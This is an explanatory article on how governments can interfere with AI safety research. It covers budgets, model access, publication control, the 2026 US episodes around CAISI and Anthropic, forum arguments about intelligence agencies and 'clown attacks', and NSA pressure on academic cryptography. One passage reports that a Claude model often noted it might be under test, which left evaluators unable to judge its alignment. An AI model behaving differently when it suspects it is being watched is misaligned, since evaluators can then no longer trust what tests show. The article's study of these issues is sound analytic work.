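# Government interference with AI safety research: threats, evidence and protective responses

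## What counts as government interference with AI safety research

Government interference with AI safety research is state action that stops, weakens, redirects or hides work on the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI), whether or not that was the aim. Governments can interfere openly, through budgets, orders and laws, or covertly, through intelligence agencies. Cryptographers faced both kinds of interference decades ago. The best-documented AI cases date from 2025 and 2026, when the US government began to treat the most capable models as a national security issue.

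### The research and the people who do it

AI safety research is work to find, measure and reduce the dangers of advanced AI systems, including testing models for dangerous abilities. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) limits the field to technical work that makes AI "more trustworthy rather than merely more powerful" and sorts it into four areas. Risk assessment estimates how likely and how severe a harm would be. Development covers building a system to a stated specification and checking that the system meets it. Control means monitoring a system in use and stepping in when it misbehaves. Societal resilience means preparing for failures that still occur, for instance by patching software faster or screening orders for synthetic DNA.

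Much AI safety research relies on evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or how it behaves. An "uplift study", for example, measures how much a model adds to the abilities of a would-be attacker. The results can be awkward for everyone involved. Bengio and colleagues report that Apollo Research, an outside testing group, examined one of Anthropic's Claude models and noticed that its output often mentioned the possibility that it was being tested. Apollo concluded that its evaluations could not give reliable evidence of how well the model's real behaviour matched Anthropic's intentions. A tester needs access to the model to reach such a result, and the freedom to publish to report it.

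Few people work on AI safety, and they are spread across companies, government institutes, universities and non-profit groups. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) put the whole field at about 1,100 full-time workers, some 600 in technical research and 500 in policy, governance and advocacy. It counted about 40 technical safety staff at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) had about 75 people across both categories. Its American counterpart, the Commerce Department's testing centre, had 10. That centre was called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025, then the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and became CAISSI in autumn 2026. Most university groups had fewer than 20 people, and METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models (the most capable models at a given time), had 31. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis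 2025* acknowledges that these rough figures rest partly on intuition, as well as on staff pages and LinkedIn. One reader inferred from past revisions that the true total might be 50% higher, or even double. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, the columnist Olson (2026) guessed that the people concerned might fit on a single transatlantic flight. On any of these estimates, a government that closes one office or removes one director affects a noticeable part of the field.

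### What the work depends on

Companies fund their safety teams from revenue, universities rely largely on public grants, and non-profit groups rely on donations. A government institute depends on a budget line, which a legislature or minister can eliminate without forbidding any research. CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, according to the Associated Press in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026).

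Access to models is harder to get than money. Nobody outside a company, including a government, can test an unreleased model unless the company provides it. CAISI announced in May 2026 that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to let it examine models before release. Developers often give CAISI versions with safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can see what the models can do without them. Independent researchers have had much less access. *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) described terms of service under which leading companies could ban or even sue people who tested their products for safety flaws. These testers also risked liability under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a US law against hacking. A government can therefore put pressure on either the company that grants access or the researcher who tests without permission.

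Government scientists also need their superiors' permission to publish, and company researchers need their employer's. The Associated Press notes that companies can limit the access of the outside firms that evaluate them, or stop using those firms. CAISI's agreements provide for testing in classified settings, where only people with a security clearance see the results.

Research groups also recruit across borders, so they depend on visas and on rules about which nationalities may handle which technology. Bengio and colleagues drew on more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. A rule that treats researchers differently by nationality can split a team, even if every member can still work alone.

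### The channels

Each of these dependences gives a state something to withhold or to threaten. The channels through which it can do so are these:

- Funding and staffing: in April 2026 the White House forced out the new director of CAISI, Collin Burns, four days into the job, as Tom's Hardware recounts in *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.
- Control of publication: White House officials reportedly told CAISI in June 2026 to stop publishing its assessments of models.
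- Control of access: on 12 June 2026 the White House barred all foreign nationals, inside and outside the United States, from using two Anthropic models.
- Penalties on companies: in March 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label that can shut a supplier out of defence work, after the company refused to loosen its limits on autonomous weapons.
- Investigations and travel limits: a prosecutor might demand a researcher's correspondence, or a ministry might refuse a scientist permission to attend a conference abroad.
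- Espionage and sabotage: cryptographers suspect that the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence agency, deliberately weakened a published standard for generating random numbers.
- Capture: a testing institute might keep its name and its staff but clear its conclusions with the officials or companies whose conduct it should check.

Interference is covert when whoever is responsible stays hidden. Espionage, sabotage, infiltration and hidden influence campaigns are usually covert, while the other channels can be open or covert. For example, openly cutting a budget may have the same result as privately asking a grant officer to withhold funding.

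Capture is interference in which a safety body survives but comes to serve the aims of those who control it. It is hard to detect because the body keeps publishing reports, and an outsider would have to know what they left out. Critics have raised this fear about the same American institute for opposing reasons. McBride (2024), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Must Not Undermine NIST’s Integrity*, warned that safety testing would politicise the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement agency that houses the centre, since anyone with a stake in a model's result would try to influence it. McBride cited press reports, based on anonymous sources, that NIST staff had threatened to resign over the appointment of Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher with links to the effective altruism movement. Two years later, under a different president, two former officials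 told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. In that account, critics feared that findings might be softened to suit the technology industry, while others thought that closeness to the president could bring the centre more money and influence. Neither account documents an altered finding.

Securitisation means treating a subject as a matter of national security, on which security officials decide, often in secret. It can open several channels of interference at once. Senator Budd (2026), in *CAISI Letter*, quotes an example from President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, which instructed the Treasury secretary and the heads of the NSA and of the government's cybersecurity agency to "develop and maintain a classified benchmarking process" for the cyber abilities of advanced models. Such secrecy has a clear purpose, because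 a detailed public account of how a model breaks into computers could help attackers, but it also means that scientists without clearance can no longer check the tests.

This harm can occur without anyone intending it. *Locked Down*, by the policy writer Leicht, describes control over AI passing to intelligence agencies through hurried and mostly well-meant reactions to real dangers. Officials often reverse part of each step, but usually not all of it. Once the important information is secret, the agencies that hold it can argue that only they understand the problem, which brings them more information. Leicht thinks the security risks are real and some securitisation is inevitable, but he objects to leaving the intelligence agencies in sole charge.

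### Regulation, priorities and intent

Taken literally, a definition based on effect would count every budget cut and safety rule as interference. It needs a further test to distinguish interference from ordinary governing.

The US National Science and Technology Council's *A Framework for Federal Scientific Integrity Policy and Practice* (2023) provides one such test, defining interference as "inappropriate, scientifically unjustified intervention in the conduct, management, communication, or use of science". Its examples include holding back a scientific product for reasons other than technical merit or advance notice, and removing scientists to undermine their work. This definition is narrower than the one above because it excludes interventions with a good scientific justification. It is also politically contested. An executive order of May 2025 told agencies to rescind scientific integrity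 policies adopted after 19 January 2021 and to write new ones around aims such as transparency, reproducibility and peer review. Barbati-Dajches (2025), in *With New Guidance, Trump Administration Deceptively Targets Scientific Integrity*, objected on behalf of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, that the resulting guidance never mentioned the independence of science and left unclear who would enforce accountability for political interference. Such disputes predate the order. The primer *Federal Scientific Integrity Policies* records allegations against administrations of both parties, and a 2013 ruling in which a federal judge overturned a decision by President Obama's health secretary as politically motivated and scientifically unjustified.

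For research outside government, the UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights' *General comment No. 25* (2020) provides a more exact test. The Committee interprets a treaty that obliges states to respect the freedom of research, and reads that freedom to include protection from undue influence, cooperation across borders and sharing results with the public wherever possible. A state may limit the freedom if it does so by law, for the general welfare in a democratic society, and in a way compatible with the nature of the right. The limit must also be proportionate, and the state must choose the least restrictive means that would work. The state bears a strict burden of justification when it limits the content of research rather than the way researchers carry it out. The United States has signed but not ratified the treaty, so the test can be used to assess its actions but does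 not legally bind it.

Ordinary regulation can meet these conditions. A law requiring every developer to test its models before release will take up safety teams' time, and so will a rule protecting the human subjects of an uplift study. But both are public and apply to everyone equally, courts can review them, and neither interferes with the findings.

A change of priorities is harder to classify, because elected governments are entitled to spend public money on different problems from their predecessors. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US centre in 2025, he presented the change as a turn away from regulation, but according to Tom's Hardware the centre went on testing for much the same cyber, biological and chemical risks. That looks like a legitimate, open shift. A shift becomes interference when officials dictate or hide results, or prevent people outside government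 from taking up the abandoned work. The UN Committee is stricter, presuming against any removal of programmes that science needs, and against legal changes that reduce international collaboration, unless the state can show that they are necessary and proportionate. Few finance ministries would accept that rule for annual budgets, and the line stays blurred in practice because a deep enough cut can end a programme just as an order to close it would.

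Motive alone does not settle whether an action counts as interference either, as the directive of 12 June shows. Anthropic responded by switching off Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for all users, as Bloomberg Government reported in *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). Officials feared that users could get round Fable 5's safeguards against cyberattacks and bioweapons, a Wall Street Journal reporter explained in PBS's *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive*. An order meant to contain a danger must therefore also have shut out any independent researchers who were studying the models and might have measured that danger. The directive would not count as interference if judged only by its intent, but it would look like an attack on research if judged only by its effect. The distinction matters in practice because an exemption for researchers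 would fix an unintended side effect but do little to stop an official who wanted the research to end.

### Four questions and three grades of evidence

The cases differ in country, decade and method, so it helps to put the same questions to each:

1. What did the state do, and on whose order?
2. Which safety work stopped, changed or became secret?
3. Was that the aim or a side effect?
4. What reversed it, if anything did?

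Who can undo an order depends on where it came from. A court can strike down a formal designation, but it has little to review when an adviser has made a telephone call. Naming the work that was lost helps prevent counting every dispute between a government and an AI company as an attack on safety research. Where the interference was reversed, the reversal is the closest thing to an experiment on which protections work.

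The evidence for these answers is very uneven in quality and falls into three grades. The best is official text or a court record, such as an executive order, a budget, an agency's announcement or a judgment. It establishes what officials ordered, but seldom why. Where an official document relies on press reports, however, it is no better evidence than those reports. Budd's letter quotes the executive order directly, but cites only "reports" for the halt to CAISI's publications. Representative Khanna's letter (2026), which asked the Commerce Department to justify the removal of CAISI's leaders, also relies on what "public reporting indicates".

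Press reports come next, and it matters whether they name their sources. Named sources have a reputation to lose, while unnamed sources may know more but may also have a side in the dispute. The Wall Street Journal article that the Hindustan Times carried as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* relies largely on "people familiar with the matter" and describes officials disagreeing over who should control model testing, so its sources' accounts deserve both close reading and a little caution. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* sets out the same events at CAISI in order, but retelling them doesn't add a new source, so it supports the earlier report less than it seems to.

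Inference is the weakest grade of evidence, and most claims about motive are inferences. The Journal reported as fact that the White House had asked Burns to resign, but reported only that "some officials felt" its feud with Anthropic was the reason. That is an inference even if insiders drew it. Claims of covert interference also usually start as inferences, because the state has concealed the documents that would prove them, and some remain so for decades. An inference from motive, opportunity and precedent can still be reasonable if the innocent explanation gets the same scrutiny.

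## The argument that intelligence agencies would target the people working on AI safety

In 2023 a contributor to two online forums argued that intelligence agencies might disrupt, divide or take over the small community of people who work on AI safety. *EA is underestimating intelligence agencies and this is dangerous* makes the general case. It appeared on the forum of effective altruism (EA), a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good and has many members in AI safety. The same author wrote a longer post that was also published on LessWrong, a forum whose members have long been interested in AI risk. It described a technique the agencies could use, which the author called a "clown attack".

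Neither post documents any operation against AI safety researchers, so the claim that agencies would target them is an inference. The first post's worked example is hypothetical and comes from virology, and the second post draws on the Snowden leaks and the Covid-19 pandemic.

### The premises and the conclusion

The argument has four premises:

1. Intelligence agencies want powerful AI for information warfare and military advantage.
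2. People who want to slow or restrict AI stand in the way.
3. The most capable parts of an agency are the hardest to observe, so outsiders underestimate it.
4. One official, or a small clique, can approve an operation.

If all four hold, someone in an agency may one day decide to remove the most effective advocates of AI safety, and the community will not expect it. The author's example is gain-of-function research, in which scientists make a pathogen more dangerous in order to study it. Suppose that relations between the United States and China reach a new low and American security officials suddenly come to favour this research. An agency's leaders, one powerful official or a corrupt clique might then target its most effective opponents. The plan would only have to look good enough for somebody to approve it, or for an ambitious officer to think it would please the boss.

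The post on clown attacks applies this reasoning to AI. It counts campaigners for a pause in AI development among the "inconvenient people" whom powerful actors might want to eliminate, and lists large technology companies as well as states as suspects. It also compares the AI safety community with earlier groups that the CIA infiltrated or the FBI filled with informants, and describes it as much the same kind of target. That comparison could be strong evidence if the post listed such groups and similar groups that the agencies left alone, but it lists neither.

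Most of the original post explains why outsiders would underestimate an agency. Much of what the public hears comes from former employees, and corrupt or badly run offices are overrepresented among these accounts because they lose staff faster than good ones. Offices with valuable secrets and interesting work keep their people. An agency may also find it useful to look incompetent. These arguments are plausible, but the post overstates how well agencies keep secrets when it claims that their employees "virtually never" accept bribes from foreign agents. Aldrich Ames of the CIA and Robert Hanssen of the FBI both sold secrets to Moscow for years.

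The last step of the argument estimates how much the danger reduces the expected value of the community's work. If that value would otherwise be V, and there is a probability p that the community will cease to exist before it delivers anything, the expected value falls to (1 − p)V. A 10% chance of destruction therefore removes about 10% of the value. This calculation is correct only if destruction wipes out everything. In practice, published results survive, and researchers who lose one employer can often find another. By the same formula, a precaution that cut the risk from 10% to 8% would be worthwhile only if it took up less than about 2% of the community's effort.

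The 10% is an illustration. When a reader asked for a real estimate, the author gave about 30% for AI safety being attacked or destroyed by 2033, and later explained that this meant heavy, repeated attacks and serious damage. The author reasoned that anything below 20% would imply a risk of under 2% a year, which the FTX affair alone ruled out. FTX was a cryptocurrency exchange, run by a major donor to EA causes, that collapsed in 2022 amid fraud. Its failure hurt the movement badly, but nobody has traced it to an intelligence agency. It is evidence about how often disasters of any kind hit the community, but very weak evidence about covert attacks.

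### Clown attacks

A clown attack discredits an idea by making ridiculous people its most visible supporters. Others then avoid the idea, even though nobody has refuted it, because being associated with those people would lower their social status. The attacker doesn't have to hire such supporters, since most ideas attract a few. Making them more prominent would be enough, for instance by adjusting what a social media feed shows. Because most of these supporters are sincere, the attacker can easily deny involvement.

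The argument's main example is the hypothesis that Covid-19 escaped from a laboratory, which many people associated for a time with right-wing conspiracy theories. The equivalent for AI safety would be to ensure that most of the warnings the public hears come from cranks.

The author puts the probability that clown attacks are prevalent, and that governments or intelligence agencies deliberately use them, at more than about 70%. The author is more than about 90% confident that the human brain is highly vulnerable to such attacks and that ignorance of them is a security risk. These are personal estimates, and the author cites no experiment on clown attacks and no document in which an agency ordered one. The higher estimate does little to support the lower one, since people may well shun ideas with embarrassing supporters even if no government has ever exploited the habit.

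Readers on LessWrong disagreed about how much of this to accept. One thought it about 70% likely that somebody had deliberately used the technique, and considered the laboratory hypothesis a good candidate, but saw no evidence that it was widespread. The same reader added that AI safety seemed to be gaining respectability, since the heads of the major AI companies had signed a statement on the risk of extinction. Another thought that genuine clowns carry out most clown attacks, rather than competent agencies. A harsher critic rejected almost the whole post, arguing that human minds are much more robust than software and that AI companies are too busy building AI to manipulate their critics.

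When one reader objected that the Guardian, the New York Times and other large outlets had covered Edward Snowden's revelations favourably, the author agreed that the Western press had done a good job. The author also withdrew any suggestion that governments promote the "degrowth" movement to discredit doubts about technological progress, calling it only an illustration. The main remaining example is the laboratory hypothesis. The author shows that it acquired disreputable supporters, but not that anyone arranged this.

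### Whether agencies would see safety researchers as opponents

The premise that agencies want AI is the best supported of the four. Mulligan (2026), in *Espionage in Our AI Future*, an article in the CIA's journal, traces the agency's interest to 1964, when it was worried about Soviet advances in "artificial-intelligence". The forum post *We are already in a persuasion-transformed world and must take precautions* argues that agencies also have a competitive motive. If American companies refused to develop tools for manipulating people while Chinese companies went ahead, it argues, American agencies would fear falling behind and press the issue.

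Wanting AI does not make an agency hostile to people who study its dangers. In 1964 the CIA was worried about a foreign rival. The argument for a link between wanting AI and targeting safety researchers relies on the Vietnam War, when campus protests and the exposure of the Jasons, a secret group of physicists who advised the Pentagon, drove several members to resign. On this account, the US government learned that losing the support of scientists can damage its military power, which gave it a reason to care what a small technical elite believes. The episode shows that scientists' dissent matters to a military, but it is no precedent for an agency breaking up a group of researchers, because the Jasons' troubles came from protesters and a leak to the press.

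Some readers doubted that intelligence agencies would want to target the movement. A commenter on *EA is underestimating intelligence agencies and this is dangerous* described effective altruism as a distilled form of the Western elite's ideology, which Western agencies would have little reason to attack. The commenter thought the agencies had not invested in EA because they were neither efficient nor far-sighted, and that EA should encourage its members to take jobs in national security. A LessWrong reader argued that an elite clever enough to steer events in secret should also realise that it could lose control to an AI, and that even the most cynical military has an interest in the world surviving. The author replied that competition could push everyone into risks that nobody wants. This reply is fair, because an agency can take the dangers of AI seriously and still fear a rival's AI more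 than its own.

Events since 2023 suggest that the premise holds for only some safety work. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic shows that officials will punish a company whose safety limits get in their way, although they did so openly. But the June 2026 order on classified cyber tests gave the NSA a role in safety research. An agency that wants such tests has more reason to recruit or control the people who can design them than to drive them away. Campaigners for a pause in AI development do not offer that skill, and they ask for something that an agency in an arms race would probably oppose. If covert disruption happens, it is therefore more likely to target them than evaluators, who have more reason to worry about agencies controlling their work.

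### Who could approve an operation

The claim that one official or clique could start an operation draws on a comment that subordinates in government often do what they believe a superior wants without an explicit order. But the US National Security Act formally requires the president to approve covert action in writing and to keep the congressional intelligence committees informed. It also forbids covert action intended to influence American politics or public opinion.

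Experts disagree about how well such controls work. Lawfare's *A Critique of the Latest Snowden Disclosures* defends the American system, in which congressional committees receive the details of intelligence work but the public does not. In *Intelligence Oversight in Times of Transnational Impunity*, Bigo, Mc Cluskey and Tréguer argue that academic studies of oversight have typically played down the violence of secret agencies and often served to justify weak controls.

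A rogue clique would ignore the approval process, so the law cannot rule out what the author fears, but it does make such an operation riskier for the people involved. One officer might be able to plant a rumour or recruit an informant without permission. A campaign to break up a community spread over dozens of organisations would take money, staff and time, and every additional participant could expose it. A small rogue operation is therefore believable, but one that could destroy the field is much less so.

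### The dispute over competence

The author's argument requires only part of an agency to be competent, since on the "mixed competence" model a capable core can exist alongside wasteful and corrupt offices. An agency would be harmless only if it were both technically backward and too corrupt to run operations, and the author considers it extremely naive to believe this of agencies in the United States, Russia or China. That seems right, but it doesn't show that an agency could steer a community of researchers without anyone noticing.

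Outside the forums, opinions of the agencies differ widely. Brookings' *The Highly Competent NSA* (2014) praises the agency's ability and maintains that the Snowden leaks revealed no malevolence, so it supports the argument's claims about competence but contradicts those about intent. UnHerd's *The breakdown of the CIA* (2025), by a former CIA contractor, says the agency lost its way years ago and describes its overseas stations as humdrum embassy offices where the host country's intelligence service can constantly watch the staff. The two descriptions could both be accurate, because the NSA's work of breaking codes takes different skills from the CIA's work of running agents.

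Others doubt that good information leads to effective action. Zegart (2023), a scholar of intelligence, warns that the agencies will struggle to give policymakers timely insight, however much money they receive, unless they reorganise faster. Schneier's *The Limitations of Intelligence* discusses a chemical attack by the Syrian government that went ahead although American agencies had at least three days' warning. An agency could likewise read every AI safety researcher's private messages and have little idea how to act on them.

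LessWrong readers listed failures by the US military and intelligence agencies. The wars in Iraq and Afghanistan went badly, and American officers passed exaggerated reports of the Afghan army's strength up the chain of command. Snowden reached Russia although US intelligence badly wanted him back. The data company Palantir had to sue the Army over its procurement. The author conceded that the word "hypercompetent" had been a poor choice and that the military's record in contracting was strong evidence against it, but still thought that a small, capable inner group might exist. Such a group would use its trusted people and best technology sparingly to avoid exposing them.

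This defence makes the theory hard to falsify, as the author admitted. A capable group that rarely acts would leave almost the same public record as a group that does not exist. The former CIA contractor concludes that the agency uses the same secrecy "to conceal its decay". Secrecy is compatible with both accounts, so it is not evidence for one over the other.

A smaller dispute over lie detectors shows how this reasoning can go wrong. *EA is underestimating intelligence agencies and this is dangerous* argues that reliable lie detection would transform how agencies control their own staff, and calls it "unambiguously a mistake" to dismiss the present technology as inaccurate. A commenter checked the paper cited for this claim and found that it did not support it. The paper's abstract lists the limitations of brain-scan lie detection and advises courts to keep excluding such evidence. The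 commenter also quoted a 2016 paper explaining that measures of arousal or attention cannot directly reveal deception, whatever instrument records them.

Elsewhere the author argued that people who doubt lie detection, including honest experts, "are not to be trusted", because the field is a natural target for government disinformation. That may occasionally be true of an expert, but as a general rule it lets a believer dismiss any contrary finding. If more experts disagree, the believer can assume a larger deception.

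### What silence is worth as evidence

No public evidence shows that an intelligence agency has carried out the kind of covert attack on the AI safety community that the posts describe. This lack of evidence is reassuring only to the extent that such an attack would be likely to become public.

If the prior probability that agencies secretly interfere with a community like this one is 20%, then about 200 of every 1,000 such communities are targets. If interference also has a 90% chance of leaving no public trace, 180 of those 200 see nothing, and so do the 800 that are not targets. Of the 980 communities that see nothing, 180 are targets, so seeing nothing lowers the probability that a community is a target only from 20% to about 18%.

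If interference stays hidden only 30% of the time, 60 of the 200 targeted communities find no trace of it. The probability that a community was targeted, given that it found no trace, falls to 60/860, or about 7%. In general, if the prior probability of targeting is p and interference stays hidden with probability h, the probability of targeting after finding no trace is ph / (ph + 1 − p).

| Chance that interference leaves no trace | Estimate after finding none |
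|---|---|
| 100% | 20% |
| 90% | 18% |
| 30% | 7% |

Even if interference never leaves a trace, finding no evidence of it leaves the estimate at 20%. Becoming more suspicious because there is no evidence is a mistake in arithmetic, however skilled the agencies may be.

The disagreement is therefore about h, the chance that an operation would stay hidden. It should be high for a single well-placed informant and much lower for a long campaign with many participants. The NSA's interference with cryptography stayed out of public view for years, which is some reason not to assume that h is low. But a continuing operation is less likely to stay hidden the longer it runs. If it has a 90% chance of staying hidden in each year, independently of the others, its chance of staying hidden for ten years is about 35%, and a decade without exposure would lower the estimated probability that it exists from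 20% to about 8%.

The same reasoning applies to apparent signs of interference. Communities quarrel, lose donors and attract hostile press even when no government interferes, so a bitter feud or a ridiculous spokesman is evidence of interference only to the extent that interference makes it more likely. If 10% of targeted communities show such signs, and so do 10% of the others, seeing them leaves the estimate unchanged at 20%.

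### What would count for or against the claim

By this standard, most of the author's observations are weak evidence. In the post on clown attacks, the author describes a world in which governments have long had powerful tools for manipulating minds and says that it "would look a lot like this one", but grants in the same passage that a world without such tools would look much the same. The author finds no observation that distinguishes the two worlds, and so places the burden of proof on anyone who thinks that people's minds are safe. This can be a sensible rule for deciding on precautions, but it does not make the danger more probable.

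A reader argued that if technology companies could steer people's minds, they would use the ability to sell things, so the many badly targeted advertisements suggest that they cannot. The author answered that companies had noticed that uncannily accurate advertisements drive users away, and so might make their targeting worse on purpose. If both good and bad targeting are consistent with companies having this ability, advertisements cannot be used to test whether they have it. The author did warn readers about unfalsifiable theories and acknowledged that there is little good data apart from policy results and publicly known operations.

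An authenticated agency document that names an AI safety organisation as a target for disruption would strongly support the claim. So would sworn testimony from someone who took part in such an operation, or a technical investigation that traces a network of false accounts inside the AI safety community to a government. Evidence that an agency only monitors AI researchers would be weaker, since agencies watch many people they never try to disrupt.

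Evidence against the claim is possible but harder to get. A large leak about an agency's influence operations might list many targets and no AI safety group, or an independent inspector with full access might search the files and find nothing. Either would lower the estimate far more than the usual lack of public evidence, because a real operation would probably have shown up in the leak or the files. The author's forecast for 2033 is a weaker test. When asked what would count as an attack, the author admitted to "muddled thinking" and said the outcome would be hard to judge. If the community had been damaged by then but nobody had identified a culprit, the damage would not show whether the forecast was right.

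Until such evidence appears, the practical question is which precautions are worth taking. The author recommends covering webcams, keeping smart devices out of the bedroom and giving up social media feeds. Covering a webcam takes almost no money or effort and also protects against ordinary criminals. Suspicion has greater drawbacks. One LessWrong reader observed that if fear of the agencies persuades safety advocates to restrain themselves, the agencies get what they want without doing anything. Another warned that if people come to associate AI safety with the need to be very paranoid, many will prefer not to think about it at all.

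## The NSA and academic cryptography, 1975 to 2015

Cryptography, the science of making and breaking codes, has the fullest public record of an intelligence agency interfering with open research on protective technology. The NSA's two jobs, reading foreign communications and securing American ones, conflict with each other. Until the 1970s, hardly anyone in the United States outside the government did serious work on codes. When universities began studying cryptography, the agency tried secrecy orders, pressure on research grants, review of papers before publication and influence over technical standards. The most serious accusation is that it planted a weakness in a public standard in 2006. The evidence consists of mathematics that anyone can check and leaked documents that few outsiders have read in full.

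### Export threats and secrecy orders

In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published the idea of public-key cryptography, in which anyone can encrypt a message with the recipient's public key, but only the recipient's private key can decrypt it. This meant strangers could communicate in secret without first exchanging a secret key. The NSA accepted that the two men had used no secret material but still considered their technique classified, according to an internal history that Corrigan-Gibbs (2014) quotes in Stanford's alumni magazine.

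*Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) explains why published cryptography research alarmed the NSA. Foreign governments might adopt codes the agency could not break, or notice weaknesses in their existing ones. The research might also help an enemy break American codes. Some American machines then in service dated from soon after the Second World War, and the NSA was designing others to last until 2030, so a single published advance could shorten the life of a great deal of equipment.

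In a July 1977 letter, Joseph Meyer warned the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional society, that publishing cryptography research could violate arms export laws. Hellman's group was due to speak at an IEEE conference that October. Meyer gave only his home address, but reporters from Science magazine discovered that he worked for the NSA. Stanford's lawyer told Hellman that publication was legal and that the university would defend him, but that he would have to serve any prison sentence himself. Hellman presented his students' papers at the conference because the university could more easily defend a professor. The government took no action.

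Many people suspected that the NSA had secretly sent the letter. A Senate committee concluded in 1978 that Meyer had acted alone. The NSA's own declassified history of the period supports this conclusion, but adds that the agency was looking hard for a way to keep cryptography from becoming public, and that Meyer had argued internally for using export law. His letter is therefore good evidence that one employee can threaten a whole field without an order from above, but only weak evidence of a covert operation.

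In 1978 the government issued official secrecy orders under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, which lets the head of a defence agency have the Patent Office forbid an inventor to disclose an invention. On 21 April George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee, received such an order for a device that protected computers from intruders. The penalty for disobeying it was two years in prison and a $10,000 fine, and the order did not give a reason, a duration or a way to appeal. The House Committee on Government Operations recorded in *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980) that Davida first heard of the order in a telephone call, which students waiting in his office overheard. The university had already distributed a technical report on the work, and he had to name the people who had received it.

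The order lasted eight weeks. Davida's university complained, newspapers across the country covered the story, and the Patent Office withdrew the order on 15 June. That summer, the patent lawyer Howard Bremer wrote that the applicants had never used the formal remedies, and he credited the withdrawal to the university administration's contacts (Bremer, 1978, *Letter from Howard W. Bremer to Reagan Scurlock*). The NSA's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, called the order a bureaucratic error by middle management, because the material was already public.

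Inman personally approved a second order, against Carl Nicolai and his partners, who had invented a cheap voice scrambler for radios and telephones. His reviewers had disagreed about the danger, and he chose to err on the side of national security. The order ended on 11 October 1978, after press coverage and questions from a senator. Reason's *Data Privacy* quotes the NSA's explanation that the dangers were "less severe than originally perceived".

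Such orders on outsiders were rare. In the 1979 fiscal year the Patent Office received 107,409 applications and imposed 243 secrecy orders, 200 of them on applications that already carried security markings. The other 43 covered inventions filed as ordinary private work. But no court had ever reviewed whether a secrecy order was justified. Inman afterwards required a board of senior staff to approve any new request, and by 1980 the NSA had only seven orders in force, six of them on inventions more than 40 years old.

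### Control of research grants

The agency also tried to influence which research received public money. In 1975 a researcher with ties to the NSA told the National Science Foundation (NSF), a leading funder of basic research at American universities, that only the NSA could legally fund work on cryptography. Fred Weingarten, the NSF official responsible, stopped making new grants in the field until his lawyers could check. Six days later they reported that they had found no such law. In April 1977 two NSA officials visited Weingarten and suggested that a presidential directive, rather than a law, gave the agency control. He replied that the lawyers had found no directive covering research either.

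The NSF agreed to send cryptography proposals to the NSA for comments on their technical quality, but refused to accept secret objections. Three weeks later, the NSA's Cecil Corry thanked the NSF for also agreeing to consider the security implications of grants. Weingarten's superior, John Pasta, told his own managers that he had not agreed to this.

Even a limited power of review could have held back valuable research. The NSA had approved a grant proposal from Ronald Rivest of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), who used the money to help develop RSA, a public-key system that came to secure much of the internet. Corrigan-Gibbs reports that the agency expressed regret over this approval in its internal history, explaining that Rivest had described his plans too generally for the reviewers to see the threat. If they had understood the proposal, they would probably have tried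 to stop the work that led to RSA.

In August 1980 the NSF told Leonard Adleman, a co-inventor of RSA, that it would not fund parts of his latest proposal, citing an "interagency matter". The NSA wanted to fund the work itself. Adleman refused, fearing that the agency would then classify his results. The NSF backed down and approved the grant in December, on condition that he hold back any results that might need classification while officials reviewed them for up to 60 days. MIT objected to these terms and negotiated different wording for Rivest's next grant.

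The Senate Intelligence Committee found in 1978 that the NSA had not pressed the NSF to refuse grants. Two years later the House Committee on Government Operations, which published the letters between the agencies, saw a pattern of the NSA exaggerating its authority, though it did not try to establish whether this was policy or the work of individual employees. The letters support the House committee's harsher view. They also show that a funder that had its own lawyers and routinely demanded written reasons could resist the NSA.

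### Voluntary review before publication

Inman first considered legislation. His legal staff drafted a bill that would have created a board with power to restrict cryptographic information for up to five years, and set prison terms of up to five years for violations, but it had no chance of passing Congress. He then began visiting universities. At Berkeley, an hour of mutual suspicion ended when the vice chancellor, Michael Heyman, asked his colleagues what they would do if Inman were telling the truth.

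As a result, the American Council on Education created the Public Cryptography Study Group in 1980 with NSF money. Its nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel. The group rejected compulsory review, partly because members without security clearances could not judge how much secrecy was necessary. Instead it proposed that authors voluntarily send papers to the NSA when they submitted them to a journal. The agency would explain, as far as it could, any changes it wanted. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, two appointed by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. The author could still ignore the committee's decision.

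Davida alone dissented. He argued that nobody could separate basic research in computer science from its applications, and that a voluntary system might lead to a compulsory one. The system stayed voluntary. By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers and raised concerns about two, which it settled with their authors. The system lasted about a decade, until the uses of cryptography multiplied and, in Inman's words, it "fell apart". According to the NSA's history, the threat that review posed to free speech was more imagined than real. The small number of objections supports this, but it cannot show how many researchers avoided sensitive topics or never submitted their papers.

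The agency was not satisfied either. Review and publication went ahead at the same time, so it feared that a "blockbuster" paper might reach readers before anyone had assessed the danger. The damage it had predicted was slow to come. Inman later told Corrigan-Gibbs that foreign demand for strong codes had grown more slowly than he expected, and that if he faced the same choice today he would ask how quickly the new systems could protect American information. Hellman also had regrets, and came to think that he had listened to his ego during the dispute instead of working out what was right.

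### The export rules and *Bernstein v. United States*

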